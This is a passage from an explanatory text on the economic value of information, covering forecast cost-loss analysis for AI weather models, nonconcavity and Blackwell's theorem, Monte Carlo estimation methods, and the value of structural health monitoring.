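The value is highest for the grower whose cost–loss ratio equals the frequency of frost. Without a forecast, that grower is indifferent between always protecting and never protecting. For this grower, the formula simplifies to *H* − *F* = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

The grower with a ratio of 0.5 loses money by following the warnings. Although the false alarm rate is only 0.1, frost-free nights are nine times as common as frosty ones, so frost follows only 47 per cent of warnings. This grower needs at least 50 per cent to justify the cost of protection, so the warnings are worth nothing to them. They are also worth nothing to the grower with a ratio of 0.02, who should protect the crop every night, because frost still occurs on 2.4 per cent of nights without a warning and protection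 is worth paying for even then. The warnings therefore help only growers with ratios between about 0.024 and 0.47.

Relative economic value is a share, and a large share can be a small amount of money. The warnings save €2.15 a night at a ratio of 0.05 and €4.60 at a ratio of 0.2, although the two relative values are not far apart. The total worth of a warning service also depends on how many users have each ratio and how much they have at stake, which a value curve does not show.

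### Value curves for weather forecasts

A yes-or-no warning gives every user the same hit rate and false alarm rate. A probability forecast lets users choose their own threshold, so one with cheap protection can act at a 5 per cent probability while one with expensive protection waits for 60 per cent. Analysts show the benefit by plotting relative economic value against the cost–loss ratio, as several studies of AI forecasting systems did in 2026.

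Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, modified Aardvark Weather, an AI system that turns raw observations from satellites, ships, balloons and ground stations into a single forecast. Their version produces an *ensemble* of 49 slightly different forecasts. They calculated the probability of an event as the share of the 49 forecasts that contained it. The events were values of temperature, wind or pressure in the highest or lowest tenth for that location.

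One day ahead, the single forecast had value only for users with cost–loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. Ten days ahead, the peak value of the single forecast was only 0.07, compared with 0.32 for the ensemble. Part of this gap comes from treating the single forecast as certain, so that every user has to act on the same yes-or-no prediction.

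A less accurate forecast can be more valuable than a more accurate one. For temperatures two to four days ahead at roughly 30 weather stations in the Pacific, the average of an ensemble of forecasts had errors up to 13 per cent larger than a single forecast did. The ensemble still had higher economic value there because its users could act on probabilities.

Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, used forecasts from two AI weather models to predict power cuts in US counties, so that utilities could position repair crews before a storm. Adding data on soil, vegetation and snow improved the predictions by 17.5 per cent a day ahead, but did not significantly change the share of the damage that fell in the counties where crews would have been waiting. Crews go to the counties at the top of the ranking, so better probabilities further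 down do not change where they are sent.

Users with very low cost–loss ratios are hard to help. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), the AI models struggled to provide value for ratios below 0.01 when the events concerned rain, wind or upper-air pressure patterns. A user with such a ratio would lose more than a hundred times the cost of protection, so by default they will protect against anything that happens more than 1 per cent of the time. A forecast can save this user money only by showing when it is safe to go without protection, and to do that it must reliably give probabilities below 1 per cent.

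### Potential and realised value

A user should take protective action when the forecast probability reaches the cost–loss ratio, provided the forecast is *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time. Almeida and colleagues applied this rule to the probabilities as the system issued them, so any miscalibration lowered the value they reported.

Many studies instead try a range of probability thresholds for each cost–loss ratio and keep the one that would have worked best on the observed events. The resulting curve shows *potential* value. Yi and Seo did this, and state that their curve does not give the realised value of a threshold chosen in advance. Golkar and colleagues also take a maximum in their formula for economic value.

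The frost warnings show how large the difference can be. Suppose the forecaster gives a 15 per cent chance of frost on the nights that would have had a warning, when frost actually occurs on 47 per cent of them. A grower with a ratio of 0.2 never protects, because 15 per cent is below 20 per cent, and so gains nothing from the forecasts. An analyst who looks back over the season finds that acting at 15 per cent would have been best, and plots a value of 0.58 for the same forecasts.

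Choosing the best threshold afterwards can also hide harm. If the forecaster had given 60 per cent on those nights, a grower with a ratio of 0.5 would have protected every time, and the value would have been −0.1. But the analyst would plot zero, because one of the thresholds is so high that the grower never acts.

Correcting the probabilities before measuring their value avoids much of this problem, as long as the correction uses separate data. *A plug-in energy-balance freezing module for transformer frost nowcasting without leaf-sensor inputs* (2026) does this for frost warnings, adjusting the probabilities on one set of data and then applying the simple rule to forecasts for 2025–2026 at 25 cost–loss ratios from 0.02 to 0.50. This also makes the comparison between forecasting methods fair, since none of them benefits from a threshold chosen with hindsight.

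*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) picks the action with the lowest expected cost under each forecast and compares that expected cost with what the action would have cost in the weather that followed. It compares them one forecast at a time because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

The choice of test cases can also raise the apparent value. *MW-Nowcast* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that predicts heavy rain up to six hours ahead from radar images. In the United States, its forecasts at four and six hours had positive value over a broad range of cost–loss ratios, while those of three other methods had almost none. Wang and colleagues picked the best threshold afterwards. They also tested the system on 4,000 radar sequences per region selected for severe weather, and took the event frequency from the same sequences. The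 comparison between methods is still informative because all of them were tested on the same storms. But the value curve describes a user who consults the forecast only when severe weather is already likely, and it leaves out most of the false alarms that could occur on quiet days.

The ensemble also has only four members, so the forecast probability can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Users with cost-loss ratios of 0.05 and 0.2 would both act as soon as one member forecast heavy rain, although protection costs the second user four times as much relative to the loss.

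Hindsight can also enter through the forecast's inputs. Golkar and colleagues found that it is easy to calculate recent rainfall and soil moisture using data up to the time being forecast, even though a utility would have had data only up to the time the forecast was issued. This error inflated the apparent skill of the land data by 42 to 53 per cent. It also made the land data look more useful than the weather forecasts several days ahead, and correcting it reversed that ranking.

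## Better instruments and more of them

Agencies that already monitor usually have to decide whether to make improvements such as buying a more accurate sensor or adding a tenth gauge to the nine they have. The value of such improvements rises unevenly, so a large gain in accuracy may be worth nothing and a small one may be worth millions.

### How value rises with accuracy

Suppose a test of the Weser's rivers is right with probability *q*, whether the river is good or bad. A manager who leaves alone every river that the test rates "good" saves 9*q*, in millions of euros a year, on the good rivers and forgoes 99(1 − *q*) on the bad ones. The manager can also ignore the test, so its value is:

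max(0, 9*q* − 99(1 − *q*)) = max(0, 108*q* − 99)

At *q* = 0.5 the test is no better than a coin toss. Its value stays at zero until it is right about 91.7 per cent of the time. Each further percentage point adds €1.08 million a year, up to €9 million for a perfect test. An agency that paid to raise the accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent would gain nothing, while raising it from 92 to 95 per cent would be worth €3.2 million a year.

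Of the €1.08 million, €0.99 million comes from misjudging fewer bad rivers. A cautious test that never rates a bad river "good" but recognises only half of the good ones would be right about 95 rivers in 100, the same as the 95 per cent test. It would be worth €4.5 million a year, compared with €3.6 million for the 95 per cent test.

### Why less uncertainty is not a benefit in itself

Designers of monitoring networks often judge an instrument by how much it reduces uncertainty. Two common measures of uncertainty are variance and *entropy*, which is used in Shannon's theory of communication. For a yes-or-no fact, both are highest when the two states are equally likely and zero when the manager is certain. The table shows how much the three tests reduce each measure on average.

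| Test | Good rivers rated "good" | Bad rivers rated "good" | Entropy removed | Variance removed | Value (€ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 90% | 10% | 45% | 39% | 0 |
| 95 per cent | 95% | 5% | 64% | 61% | 3.6 |
| Cautious | 50% | 0% | 40% | 47% | 4.5 |

The cautious test removes the least entropy but is worth the most. The 90 per cent test removes almost half of the entropy but is worth nothing, because neither result changes the manager's decision. A "bad" result lowers the chance that the river is good from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, which supports the decision already made. A "good" result raises the chance to 50 per cent, still just below the switching threshold.

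Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) note in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* that other measures of how much an uncertain input matters only rank the inputs, while the value of information also gives an amount in euros. An agency can compare that amount with the price of the data, which it cannot do with a result such as a 45 per cent cut in entropy.

### When the first data are worth nothing

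The flat start of the accuracy curve is an example of a more general result that the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984. Let θ be the amount of information, with θ = 0 meaning none, and let *V*(θ) be the expected payoff of a decision maker who has it. Under their conditions, the slope of *V* at zero is zero, so the first small amount of information adds almost nothing to the expected payoff. If more information is eventually worth something, its value must then rise at an increasing rate over some range.

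Their theorem requires that the likelihood of each reading change smoothly as θ rises from zero. It also requires a best decision rule that changes smoothly and, at θ = 0, prescribes the same action *a*₀ after every reading. The slope is then:

*V*′(0) = Σ over states [prior × payoff of *a*₀ × Σ over readings (change in likelihood)] = 0

A little information makes some readings more likely and others less likely. The likelihoods in each state must still add up to one, so their changes add up to zero. Since the manager takes nearly the same action after every reading, these changes cancel out.

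The effect is stronger because the Weser manager has only two actions. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that each action is then best over a range of beliefs, and data that only move the belief within that range are worthless. The accuracy curve is therefore flat up to 91.7 per cent.

*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) extends the theorem beyond the finite numbers of states and readings it originally covered and shows where it fails. It fails, for example, when the decision maker is exactly undecided. If the prior on the Weser were 0.55, every percentage point of accuracy above 50, including the first, would be worth €0.99 million a year.

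Another exception is an instrument that rarely gives a useful reading but is conclusive when it does. A version of the cautious test that identified only 1 per cent of the good rivers would still be worth €90,000 a year, because the manager could be certain that those few rivers were good.

The result also depends on how the quantity of information changes the readings. Several well-known economic models measure quantity by the number of independent observations with normally distributed errors, and in those models the first observations are the most valuable. But Chade and Schlee constructed a simple decision problem, using the same kind of observations, in which each additional observation is worth more than the last. Their example requires payoffs with no upper limit. Moscarini and Smith proved in 2000 that the value of further observations must eventually decline when the numbers of states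 and actions are finite. Chade and Schlee concluded that the theorem's conditions are strong, but that increasing returns are hard to rule out in any fairly general model.

Whitmeyer measures information with a quantity such as the reduction in entropy and finds diminishing returns from the first unit when the decision maker can choose the most useful kind. If someone instead picks the least useful kind, the first units are almost always worthless. A real agency is somewhere in between because it can choose only among existing instruments.

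For public monitoring, the practical danger is starting small. A pilot with a few cheap sensors may show no benefit even where a full network would pay for itself, and an agency that divides its budget evenly among many sites may measure all of them too poorly for anyone to act on the results. The danger is smaller when many people use the data, because some of them will probably be close to changing their decision. An agency that does not know its users can still check the instrument. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition, independent of the user's preferences, under which the first unit of information is worthless.

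### Which instrument is better for everyone

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that instrument A is at least as valuable as instrument B to every decision maker, with any prior and any payoffs, if and only if someone could produce B's data by adding noise to A's. The noise must not depend on the true state.

One half of the theorem is easy to see, because anyone who has A can add the noise, obtain B's data and do whatever a user of B would have done. The harder half is that if no such noise exists, B is worth more than A for some possible decision.

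The 95 per cent test is better than the 90 per cent test in this sense, because reversing one in 18 of its readings at random turns it into the 90 per cent test. But Blackwell's theorem does not rank the 95 per cent test and the cautious test. Adding noise to the 95 per cent test could not make it prove that a river is good, as the cautious test sometimes does. Adding noise to the cautious test could not make it as good at identifying bad rivers, because a river still has a 5 per cent chance of being good after the cautious test reads "bad", compared with 0.6 per cent after the 95 per cent test does.

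Which test is worth more therefore depends on the decision. When restoration costs €90 million, the cautious test is worth more. If restoration cost €190 million, the manager would do nothing by default and would need a test that reliably identified bad rivers. The 95 per cent test would then be worth €7.6 million a year, and the cautious test would be worth nothing.

Adding a gauge always makes a network better in Blackwell's sense, because users can ignore it, but replacing one kind of instrument with another usually doesn't. For example, a satellite that passes over every lake once a week and a team that samples a few lakes every day each provide information that the other cannot. An agency that switches between them should expect some users to be worse off, even if the average user gains.

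### Risk, wealth and flexibility

Hilton (1981), in *The Determinants of Information Value*, brought together the general results and found that some features of an information source affect its value in a consistent direction. However, greater risk aversion, wealth, flexibility of action or prior uncertainty does not consistently raise or lower the value of information.

Giving a manager more options can raise or lower the value of information. Suppose the Weser manager could also choose a partial clean-up that costs €20 million a year and gives a bad river a value of €125 million. This would become the prior decision, with an expected payoff of €112.5 million, and the value of perfect information would fall from €9 million to €6.5 million. The manager would be better off but would need data less. Now suppose the new option is instead to open the river to swimmers, which pays €250 million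 if the river is good and loses €100 million if it is bad. The manager would not risk this without data, so the value of perfect information would rise from €9 million to €14 million.

Whitmeyer (2022) identifies the difference in *Making Information More Valuable*. A single new option makes every kind of information at least as valuable as before, at every prior, only if it replaces only one existing action, over part of the range of beliefs where that action was best. Opening the river meets this condition because it replaces only doing nothing. The partial clean-up does not, because it is a compromise that replaces both existing actions over part of their ranges.

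Risk aversion also has no consistent effect. Lawrence points out in *Attitude towards risk, prospect variability, and the value of imperfect information* that a risk-averse user cares about how data change the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average. Suppose the manager judges each outcome by the square root of its payoff, so that four times the money counts only twice as much. This manager would need to be 74 per cent sure that a river was good before leaving it alone. A "good" reading from the 95 per cent test would make them only 68 per cent sure, so the test is worthless to them.

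But if the prior were 0.7, the same manager would pay up to €58 million a year for perfect information, compared with €33 million for a manager who cared only about the average outcome. Without data, the cautious manager restores the river and gives up a likely €200 million, which perfect information would let them collect safely. Larger financial reserves would make this manager less sensitive to risk, which would raise the value of data in the first case and lower it in the second.

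Data can also be worth more to a manager who is less uncertain beforehand. If restoration cost €20 million, perfect information would be worth €10 million a year to a manager who thought the river was as likely to be good as not, but €18 million a year to one who was 90 per cent sure it was good.

*The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* explains these results by the pattern seen in the farmer's forecast, that information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the options. When the value of information is measured in utility, this holds under fairly general conditions, whatever the decision maker's wealth or attitude to risk. A change in wealth, risk aversion or the available options can move the decision maker towards indifference or away from it.

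### Substitutes and complements

Instruments in a network also affect each other's value. They are *complements* if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and *substitutes* if they are worth less. The table shows both cases for the Weser, in millions of euros a year, assuming the two tests in each pair err independently.

| Pair | Each test alone | Both together | Loss from removing one |
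|---|---|---|---|
| Two 90 per cent tests | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Two cautious tests | 4.5 | 6.75 | 2.25 |

A single 90 per cent test cannot change the decision, but two "good" readings can. Both tests read "good" for 81 per cent of good rivers and 1 per cent of bad ones, which gives 9 × 0.81 − 99 × 0.01 = 6.3. The cautious tests are substitutes because either can change the decision alone and they often identify the same rivers, so together they find 75 per cent of the good rivers rather than 100 per cent.

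The value added by each further test varies. A third 90 per cent test would add only €0.16 million a year, because two "good" readings and one "bad" are not enough to change the decision. A fourth would add €1.7 million, because three "good" readings and one "bad" are enough. If all the tests gave wrong readings for the same rivers, for example because they all measured nitrogen when the problem was something else, extra tests would add no value.

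Di Francesco, Langtry and colleagues (2023), in *System Effects in Identifying Risk-Optimal Data Requirements for Digital Twins of Structures*, found that data sources largely substituted for one another in a maintenance decision modelled on a railway bridge in Staffordshire, England. They measured value as a share of the cost of the bridge failing. Perfect inspection data were worth 0.0332 and perfect data from stress sensors 0.0167, but the two together were worth only 0.0334. Adding the separate values would overstate their combined value by about half. Tests of the steel's strength were worth 0.0012 alone and nothing once the operator had either of the other sources. The costs and probabilities were illustrative, so the figures do not measure what the real bridge's sensors are worth.

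### Withholding an instrument's data

In an *observing system experiment*, weather agencies measure what an instrument contributes to forecasts by running a forecast system on past dates with all available data, then again without that instrument's data, and comparing the errors. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) describes the same method as a way to improve early warnings of climate tipping points.

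Agencies can also test a new source of data by running a forecast model with and without it. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration did this with its global model and data from WindBorne's balloons, and found that the data improved the forecasts, according to *The Design and Performance of Meteorological Sensors for WindBorne Global Sounding Balloons* (2026), a paper by the balloons' maker. The agency began using the data operationally in August 2025.

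The results often show that observations can largely substitute for one another. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) describes ObsCast, an AI system that combines readings from surface stations with other observations. Withholding a random 30 per cent of the stations barely changed its errors, and withholding half increased them only modestly over the first 18 hours. The errors were measured against ObsCast's own reconstruction of the weather, so this was not an independent check.

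The experiment does not show that the stations are worth little, because it measures only what an instrument adds when everything else is still working. Withholding each of the two cautious tests in turn would give losses of €2.25 million each, or €4.5 million in total, although the pair is worth €6.75 million. The same procedure would attribute the full €6.3 million to each of the two 90 per cent tests. ObsCast was also trained on data from all the stations, and the experiment withheld them only when it made its forecasts. Closing the stations permanently would also reduce the data for training later versions.

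The measured contribution also depends on the forecast system. When Almeida and colleagues withheld weather-balloon data from their version of Aardvark, the spread of its forecasts changed by about 1 per cent or less. That system gives balloons little weight, whereas established forecasting systems use them to determine air pressure.

Removing IASI, an infrared satellite sounder, increased the part of the system's forecast variance attributed to observations by 66 to 84 per cent over the first four days. The total variance changed by no more than 4 per cent because that part was small to begin with. The sounder would seem much more important in a report that quoted only the first figure than in one that quoted only the second. Both figures measure changes in how much the system's forecasts differ from one another, not changes in forecast error.

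Analysts who measure error still have to choose which error to measure. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) withheld satellite instruments one at a time from another AI system, and the loss of accuracy differed between temperature and other quantities. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) estimated how much each observation contributed to forecasts by an AI system from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In one-day forecasts of temperature about 1.5 kilometres up at balloon stations, the balloons contributed slightly more than the satellite channels did. In remote places with few direct measurements, the system relied heavily on satellites.

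### From forecast skill to money

An improvement in average forecast error does not by itself produce a financial gain, because the average includes places and days where nobody has a decision to make. A grower worried about frost gains nothing from a more accurate temperature forecast in July, but a slightly better forecast on a few cold nights in April could save the crop. Similarly, the land data improved predictions of power cuts but not the placing of repair crews.

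To estimate an instrument's value in money, an analyst can take both sets of forecasts from a withholding experiment and work out what each user would have done with each set. The difference in the users' results, given the weather that followed, is what the instrument was worth to them over that period. This takes more work than comparing forecast errors because the analyst needs to know the users' options, costs and losses. It also requires many more dates, since the two sets of forecasts will lead to different actions on only a few of them.

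## Computing the estimate and its uncertainty

The Weser example has two states and two actions, so an analyst can work it out by hand. A dam operator, however, has to consider rainfall, snowmelt, soil moisture and the flow at several points upstream, and the data are a long series of readings. Even ten unknowns with ten possible values each would give ten billion combinations. For problems like this, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which they draw random cases from the probabilities and average the results.

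### Two nested loops

Perfect information needs only one loop: draw a state, find the best action for it, repeat and average. For an imperfect instrument, the analyst needs a second loop inside the first:

1. Draw a state from the prior, then draw a reading that the instrument could give in that state.
2. Draw many states from the posterior for that reading, and average each action's payoff over them.
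3. Pick the action with the highest average and record that average.
4. Repeat for many readings, average the recorded payoffs and subtract the expected payoff of the prior decision.

The outer loop runs over possible readings, and the inner loop (steps 2 and 3) finds the best action for each one. For EVPPI, the outer loop draws values of the quantity to be learned, and the inner loop draws the other unknowns.

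With 1,000 draws in each loop, the analyst has to run the model a million times, which takes nearly 12 days at one second per run. Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013), in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, blamed such difficulties for the small number of published EVSI analyses in health economics.

### Why noise looks like value

The averages from the inner loop contain random error, and picking the highest one favours whichever action the error happens to flatter. Suppose two actions have the same true value, and the analyst estimates each with an independent normal error of standard deviation σ. The higher estimate exceeds the midpoint of the two by half the gap between them, and the average gap is 2σ/√π. On average, the higher estimate is therefore too high by:

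σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

The apparent gain is 0.56σ even though the two actions are equally good. With ten equally good actions, the false gain would be about 1.54σ.

The 90 per cent test on the Weser is worth nothing, because even after a "good" reading, restoring pays more on average than doing nothing (€110 million a year against €100 million). But if the analyst estimates the payoff of doing nothing from only 10 inner draws, the estimate will exceed €110 million 38 per cent of the time. The simulation would then value the test at €1.5 million a year on average. This false value falls to about €150,000 with 100 inner draws and almost disappears with 1,000. Adding outer draws would only estimate the same wrong value more precisely.

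The payoff of the prior decision is also a maximum of estimates, so a small sample makes it too high, which lowers the estimated value of information. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (Goda, 2016) shows that simulated EVPI is therefore too low on average, while simulated EVPPI can be wrong in either direction. In practice, the upward error in EVPPI usually matters more, because the prior decision needs only one loop and the analyst can use a large sample for it.

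Larger inner samples reduce the bias but take more computing. If the bias is inversely proportional to the number of inner draws, Goda's formula implies that halving the total error takes eight times as much computing, even with the best division between the loops, compared with four times as much for ordinary simulation.

*Multilevel* methods reduce this computation. The analyst makes many rough estimates with few inner draws, then estimates how much the answer changes each time the inner sample doubles. These changes become smaller and less variable, so each successive one needs fewer outer draws. Goda chooses the number of doublings at random and weights the results to remove the bias. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information* (2019) applies the same idea to imperfect data and reports needing considerably less computation than nested simulation.

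### Replacing the inner loop with a regression

Mark Strong, Jeremy Oakley and Alan Brennan developed a way to estimate EVPPI without the inner loop. The analyst runs the model once for each of several thousand random draws of all the unknowns. For each action, the analyst fits a smooth curve of the payoff against the quantity to be learned. The curve's height estimates the action's expected payoff given that quantity, which the inner loop would have calculated. The analyst takes the height of the highest curve at each draw, averages these heights and subtracts the payoff of the prior decision.

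*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* illustrates the fitting step with a model of air pollution and strokes. It plots the simulated number of strokes averted against the share of fine-particle pollution that comes from transport. The curve shows how the expected number rises with that share, and the scatter around it shows the uncertainty that would remain if researchers knew the share exactly. This example values information by how much it narrows an estimate. Choosing between policies would require a curve for each one, and the data would have value only if the curves crossed.

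For imperfect data, the analyst simulates one data set for each draw and fits the payoffs as a function of a summary of the data, such as the average reading. *General-Purpose Methods for Simulating Survival Data* notes that this avoids sampling from a posterior for each data set, which is the slowest part of nested simulation.

The bias is smaller because each point on the curve draws on many neighbouring simulations. The bias returns if the curve is flexible enough to follow the noise, but a curve that is too stiff can miss a change in the best action. Fitting also becomes harder with more unknowns. The software in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* switches to Gaussian process regression for five or more unknowns. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2016), in *Estimating the expected value of partial perfect information in health economic evaluations*, found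 that Gaussian process regression could still be too slow and developed a faster approximation.

Another method keeps the inner loop but runs it for only a few dozen simulated data sets. The analyst uses them to estimate how much the expected payoffs would vary with the data, then rescales the existing simulations to match that variation. In *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information using Efficient Nested Monte Carlo* (2017), this method took between 9 seconds and about two minutes, compared with around 60 days for a full nested simulation. Its estimates were slightly too high, and the paper advises using more than 30 data sets.

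### When few readings change the decision

Even with an accurate inner loop, the analyst has to average over readings, and most of them may leave the decision unchanged. Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *The Last Expectation*, studied this outer average. They work with costs, so the best action is the cheapest, and compare two formulas for the value of information:

- A: E over *y* [cost of the prior decision, given *y* − lowest cost, given *y*]
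- B: cost of the prior decision − E over *y* [lowest cost, given *y*]

The formulas are mathematically equal but behave differently in a simulation. In A, every reading that leaves the decision unchanged contributes zero. If only one reading in a hundred would change the decision, a sample of 100 will include no such readings more than a third of the time, and the estimated value will then be zero. B uses every reading, but its terms can vary widely even when the decision never changes.

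Friedli and colleagues combine the formulas with a *control variate*, a quantity whose true average the analyst already knows and can use to correct an unlucky sample. Here it is the cost of the prior decision. If its average over the sampled readings is above the known value, the sample contains too many alarming readings, and the analyst adjusts for this:

estimate = B + α × (sampled cost of the prior decision − known cost)

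Setting α to 0 gives formula B, and setting it to 1 gives formula A. The best α is the covariance between the prior decision's cost and the lowest cost, divided by the variance of the prior decision's cost. Using this α multiplies the variance of B by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two costs.

They also tried *importance sampling*, which draws the influential readings more often than they would naturally occur and gives each one less weight to compensate. This requires a rough model of which readings matter, and the analyst has to use part of the sample to build it.

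All three test cases involve a choice between doing nothing and making a repair that removes all risk of a failure costing 1,000,000. The first is a simple comparison of load and strength with a known answer. In a version with five components of strength and a repair cost of 250,000, the typical error was 122 with importance sampling and 398 with a method that spreads the samples evenly. The other two cases are a growing fatigue crack and a clay slope. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimates over 100 repetitions, each using 100 readings.

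| Case and repair cost | Approximate value | Formula A | Formula B | Combined | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack, 10,000 | 5,800 | 2,722 | 377 | 551 | 217 |
| Crack, 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,821 | 1,726 | 1,427 | 275 |
| Slope, 200,000 | 80,000 | 19,634 | 9,118 | 4,764 | 6,820 |
| Slope, 900,000 | 1,200 | 1,028 | 26,392 | 919 | 632 |

Neither formula is reliable alone. In the last row, repair costs nearly as much as failure, so the owner almost never repairs the slope. The terms in B then mostly reflect how the risk of failure varies between readings, which has nothing to do with the decision. A single estimate can easily be negative because of sampling error, even though the true value cannot be below zero.

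The combined estimate in the table uses one half of the sample to choose α for the other half. When Friedli and colleagues chose α and estimated the value from the same readings, the average estimate for the more expensive crack repair was 541, about half the correct value. They recommend the split version as a default, and importance sampling where the analyst can predict which readings matter. Importance sampling worked well for the crack, where the reading depended almost entirely on the initial crack size, but less consistently for the slope.

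The study treats the inner calculation as practically exact. Friedli and colleagues write that random errors in the failure probabilities would leave the estimates unbiased if the errors averaged zero. This is true only if the errors cannot change the choice of action. Picking the cheaper of two actions from noisy cost estimates tends to underestimate the lowest cost, which again biases the value of information upward.

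### Decisions that repeat

A bridge owner decides every year whether to repair the bridge, and an analysis that treats this as a single choice can badly misstate the value of monitoring. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of hidden damage, which would cost €2 million in each of the next two years unless the owner repairs it for €1 million. If the owner could act only today, the best choice without data would be to do nothing, at an expected cost of €0.8 million. With a perfect sensor, the owner would repair the bridge only if it were damaged, which would reduce the expected cost to €0.2 million. The sensor would therefore be worth €0.6 million.

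But suppose a routine inspection will find any damage after a year. Without the sensor, the owner expects to lose €0.4 million in the first year and then spend €0.2 million on repairs. The sensor saves only the €0.4 million, so the one-off analysis overstates its value by half. Such an analysis can also understate the value of a reading that changes nothing this year but helps the owner recognise a trend later.

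A *partially observable Markov decision process* models the whole sequence. The structure moves between conditions with probabilities that depend on its current condition and the owner's action. The owner never sees the condition directly, only readings that may be wrong, and so keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each condition. After every action and reading, the owner updates the belief by Bayes' rule. The best policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

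*V*(*b*) = max over actions [expected payoff now + γ × E over readings [*V*(*b*′)]]

Here *b* is the present belief, *b*′ is the belief after the next reading, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The value of monitoring is *V* with monitoring minus *V* without it. Because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, algorithms solve the equation for a sample of those the owner is likely to reach.

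Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi (2019), in *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments*, applied this to a corroding concrete port deck with 14,009 possible states. The owner could buy inspections when they seemed worthwhile or use permanent sensors. Excluding the cost of the sensors, permanent monitoring reduced the lifetime cost by 7 to 9 per cent compared with well-timed inspections, depending on the algorithm. The gain over having no data would be larger.

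Many owners follow fixed rules instead of the best policy. Kamariotis, Chatzi and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring-Supported Value Generation for Managing Structures and Infrastructure Systems*, say that owners rarely optimise their strategies formally, and that safety codes often prescribe inspections whatever the sensors show. Under a fixed rule, better data can raise costs. In a three-component system, Andriotis and colleagues assumed that the owner repaired a component whenever a reading indicated that it was in the worst condition. Raising the accuracy of the readings from 96 to 100 per cent increased the lifetime cost from 665.09 to 665.94. The increase is tiny but larger than the simulation error.

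Analysts often simplify the sequence of decisions to keep the calculation manageable. In *Value of information from vibration-based structural health monitoring*, Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub (2021) simulated 50 years of vibration data for a two-span bridge and assumed that the owner would repair it at most once, when the estimated failure rate passed a threshold. They also assumed that the bridge could not fail after the repair. This second assumption makes repair look better than it is but gives no value to readings taken after the repair, so its net effect on the estimate is unclear.

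### Reporting the result

An average can hide very different outcomes. Akinlotan and colleagues' frog test is worth either 17.2 frogs or nothing, with an average of 10.4 and a standard deviation of 8.4. Reporting this as 10.4 ± 8.4 wrongly suggests that a gain of about 10 is typical. The probability that the data will change nothing is usually easier to interpret.

Akinlotan and colleagues also compare three trials for choosing the age at which to release captive turtles. Each trial would release ten turtles of a single age (three, four or five) and count the survivors after a year. The trial with five-year-olds would increase expected long-term survival the most, by 3.4 percentage points, and has a 6 per cent chance of leaving the plan unchanged. The trial with three-year-olds would add 0.4 points and has a 66 per cent chance of leaving the plan unchanged. But the trial with five-year-olds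 still has a 66 per cent chance of adding less than 5 points, which could matter to a manager who needs a large improvement.

Formula A gives this distribution without extra calculation, because each of its terms is the value of one reading. Formula B's terms can mislead because they mix the value of the data with good or bad news about the world. For example, if three or fewer of the five-year-olds survived, expected long-term survival would fall by 7.3 points from the earlier forecast. The result would still be worth 6.3 points, because the managers would switch to releasing three-year-olds.

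A report should also show how the estimate changes with the prior and the payoffs, and should vary them together. For the 95 per cent test on the Weser, lowering the prior from 0.1 to 0.08 halves the estimate from €3.6 million to €1.8 million a year. Raising the value of a good river from €200 million to €240 million has the same effect, and making both changes reduces the estimate to zero. These checks take little computation when only payoffs change, because the analyst can reuse the simulated states and readings and recalculate the best actions.

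The assumed cost of a repair can affect the estimate far more than sampling error does. For erosion around a bridge's central pier, Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub valued the sensors at €4,815, with a standard error of 2 per cent, if a repair cost a thousandth as much as a failure. If it cost a hundredth as much, the value was €42,270. The standard error rose to 30 per cent because few of the simulated histories changed the repair decision.

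More simulation can make the sampling interval arbitrarily narrow, but it cannot correct a wrong decision model. The bridge study used the same structural model to generate and interpret the vibration data, which engineers call an "inverse crime". The simulated sensors captured 94 to 99 per cent of the value of knowing the erosion exactly, depending on the cost of repair. Real sensors would probably do worse, because no model matches a real bridge exactly. Analysts can test for this by generating the data with one model and having the simulated owner interpret them with another.

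Suppose the analyst and the manager on the Weser both believe a test is right 95 per cent of the time, when it is right only 90 per cent of the time. With more runs, the simulated gain will converge to €3.6 million a year and its interval will shrink towards zero width, but the manager who follows the test will lose €1.8 million a year.

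## Turning better decisions into money

The calculations so far started from payoffs in euros. To obtain those payoffs, an analyst has to work out the effects of each action, value them in euros and subtract the cost of the action.

### From a changed action to a net gain

Suppose a satellite image reveals a toxic algal bloom a week before water samples would have, so the regulator closes the lake to swimmers a week earlier. If 2,000 people would have swum that week and 5 per cent of them would have fallen ill, the earlier closure prevents 100 illnesses. If each illness costs €300 in treatment, lost work and discomfort, preventing them is worth €30,000.

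The closure also prevents 2,000 visits. Most of these visitors can swim somewhere else or spend the day another way, so the loss might be only €8 per visit, or €16,000 in total. The image is therefore worth €14,000. An analyst who counted only the illnesses would report more than twice that value.

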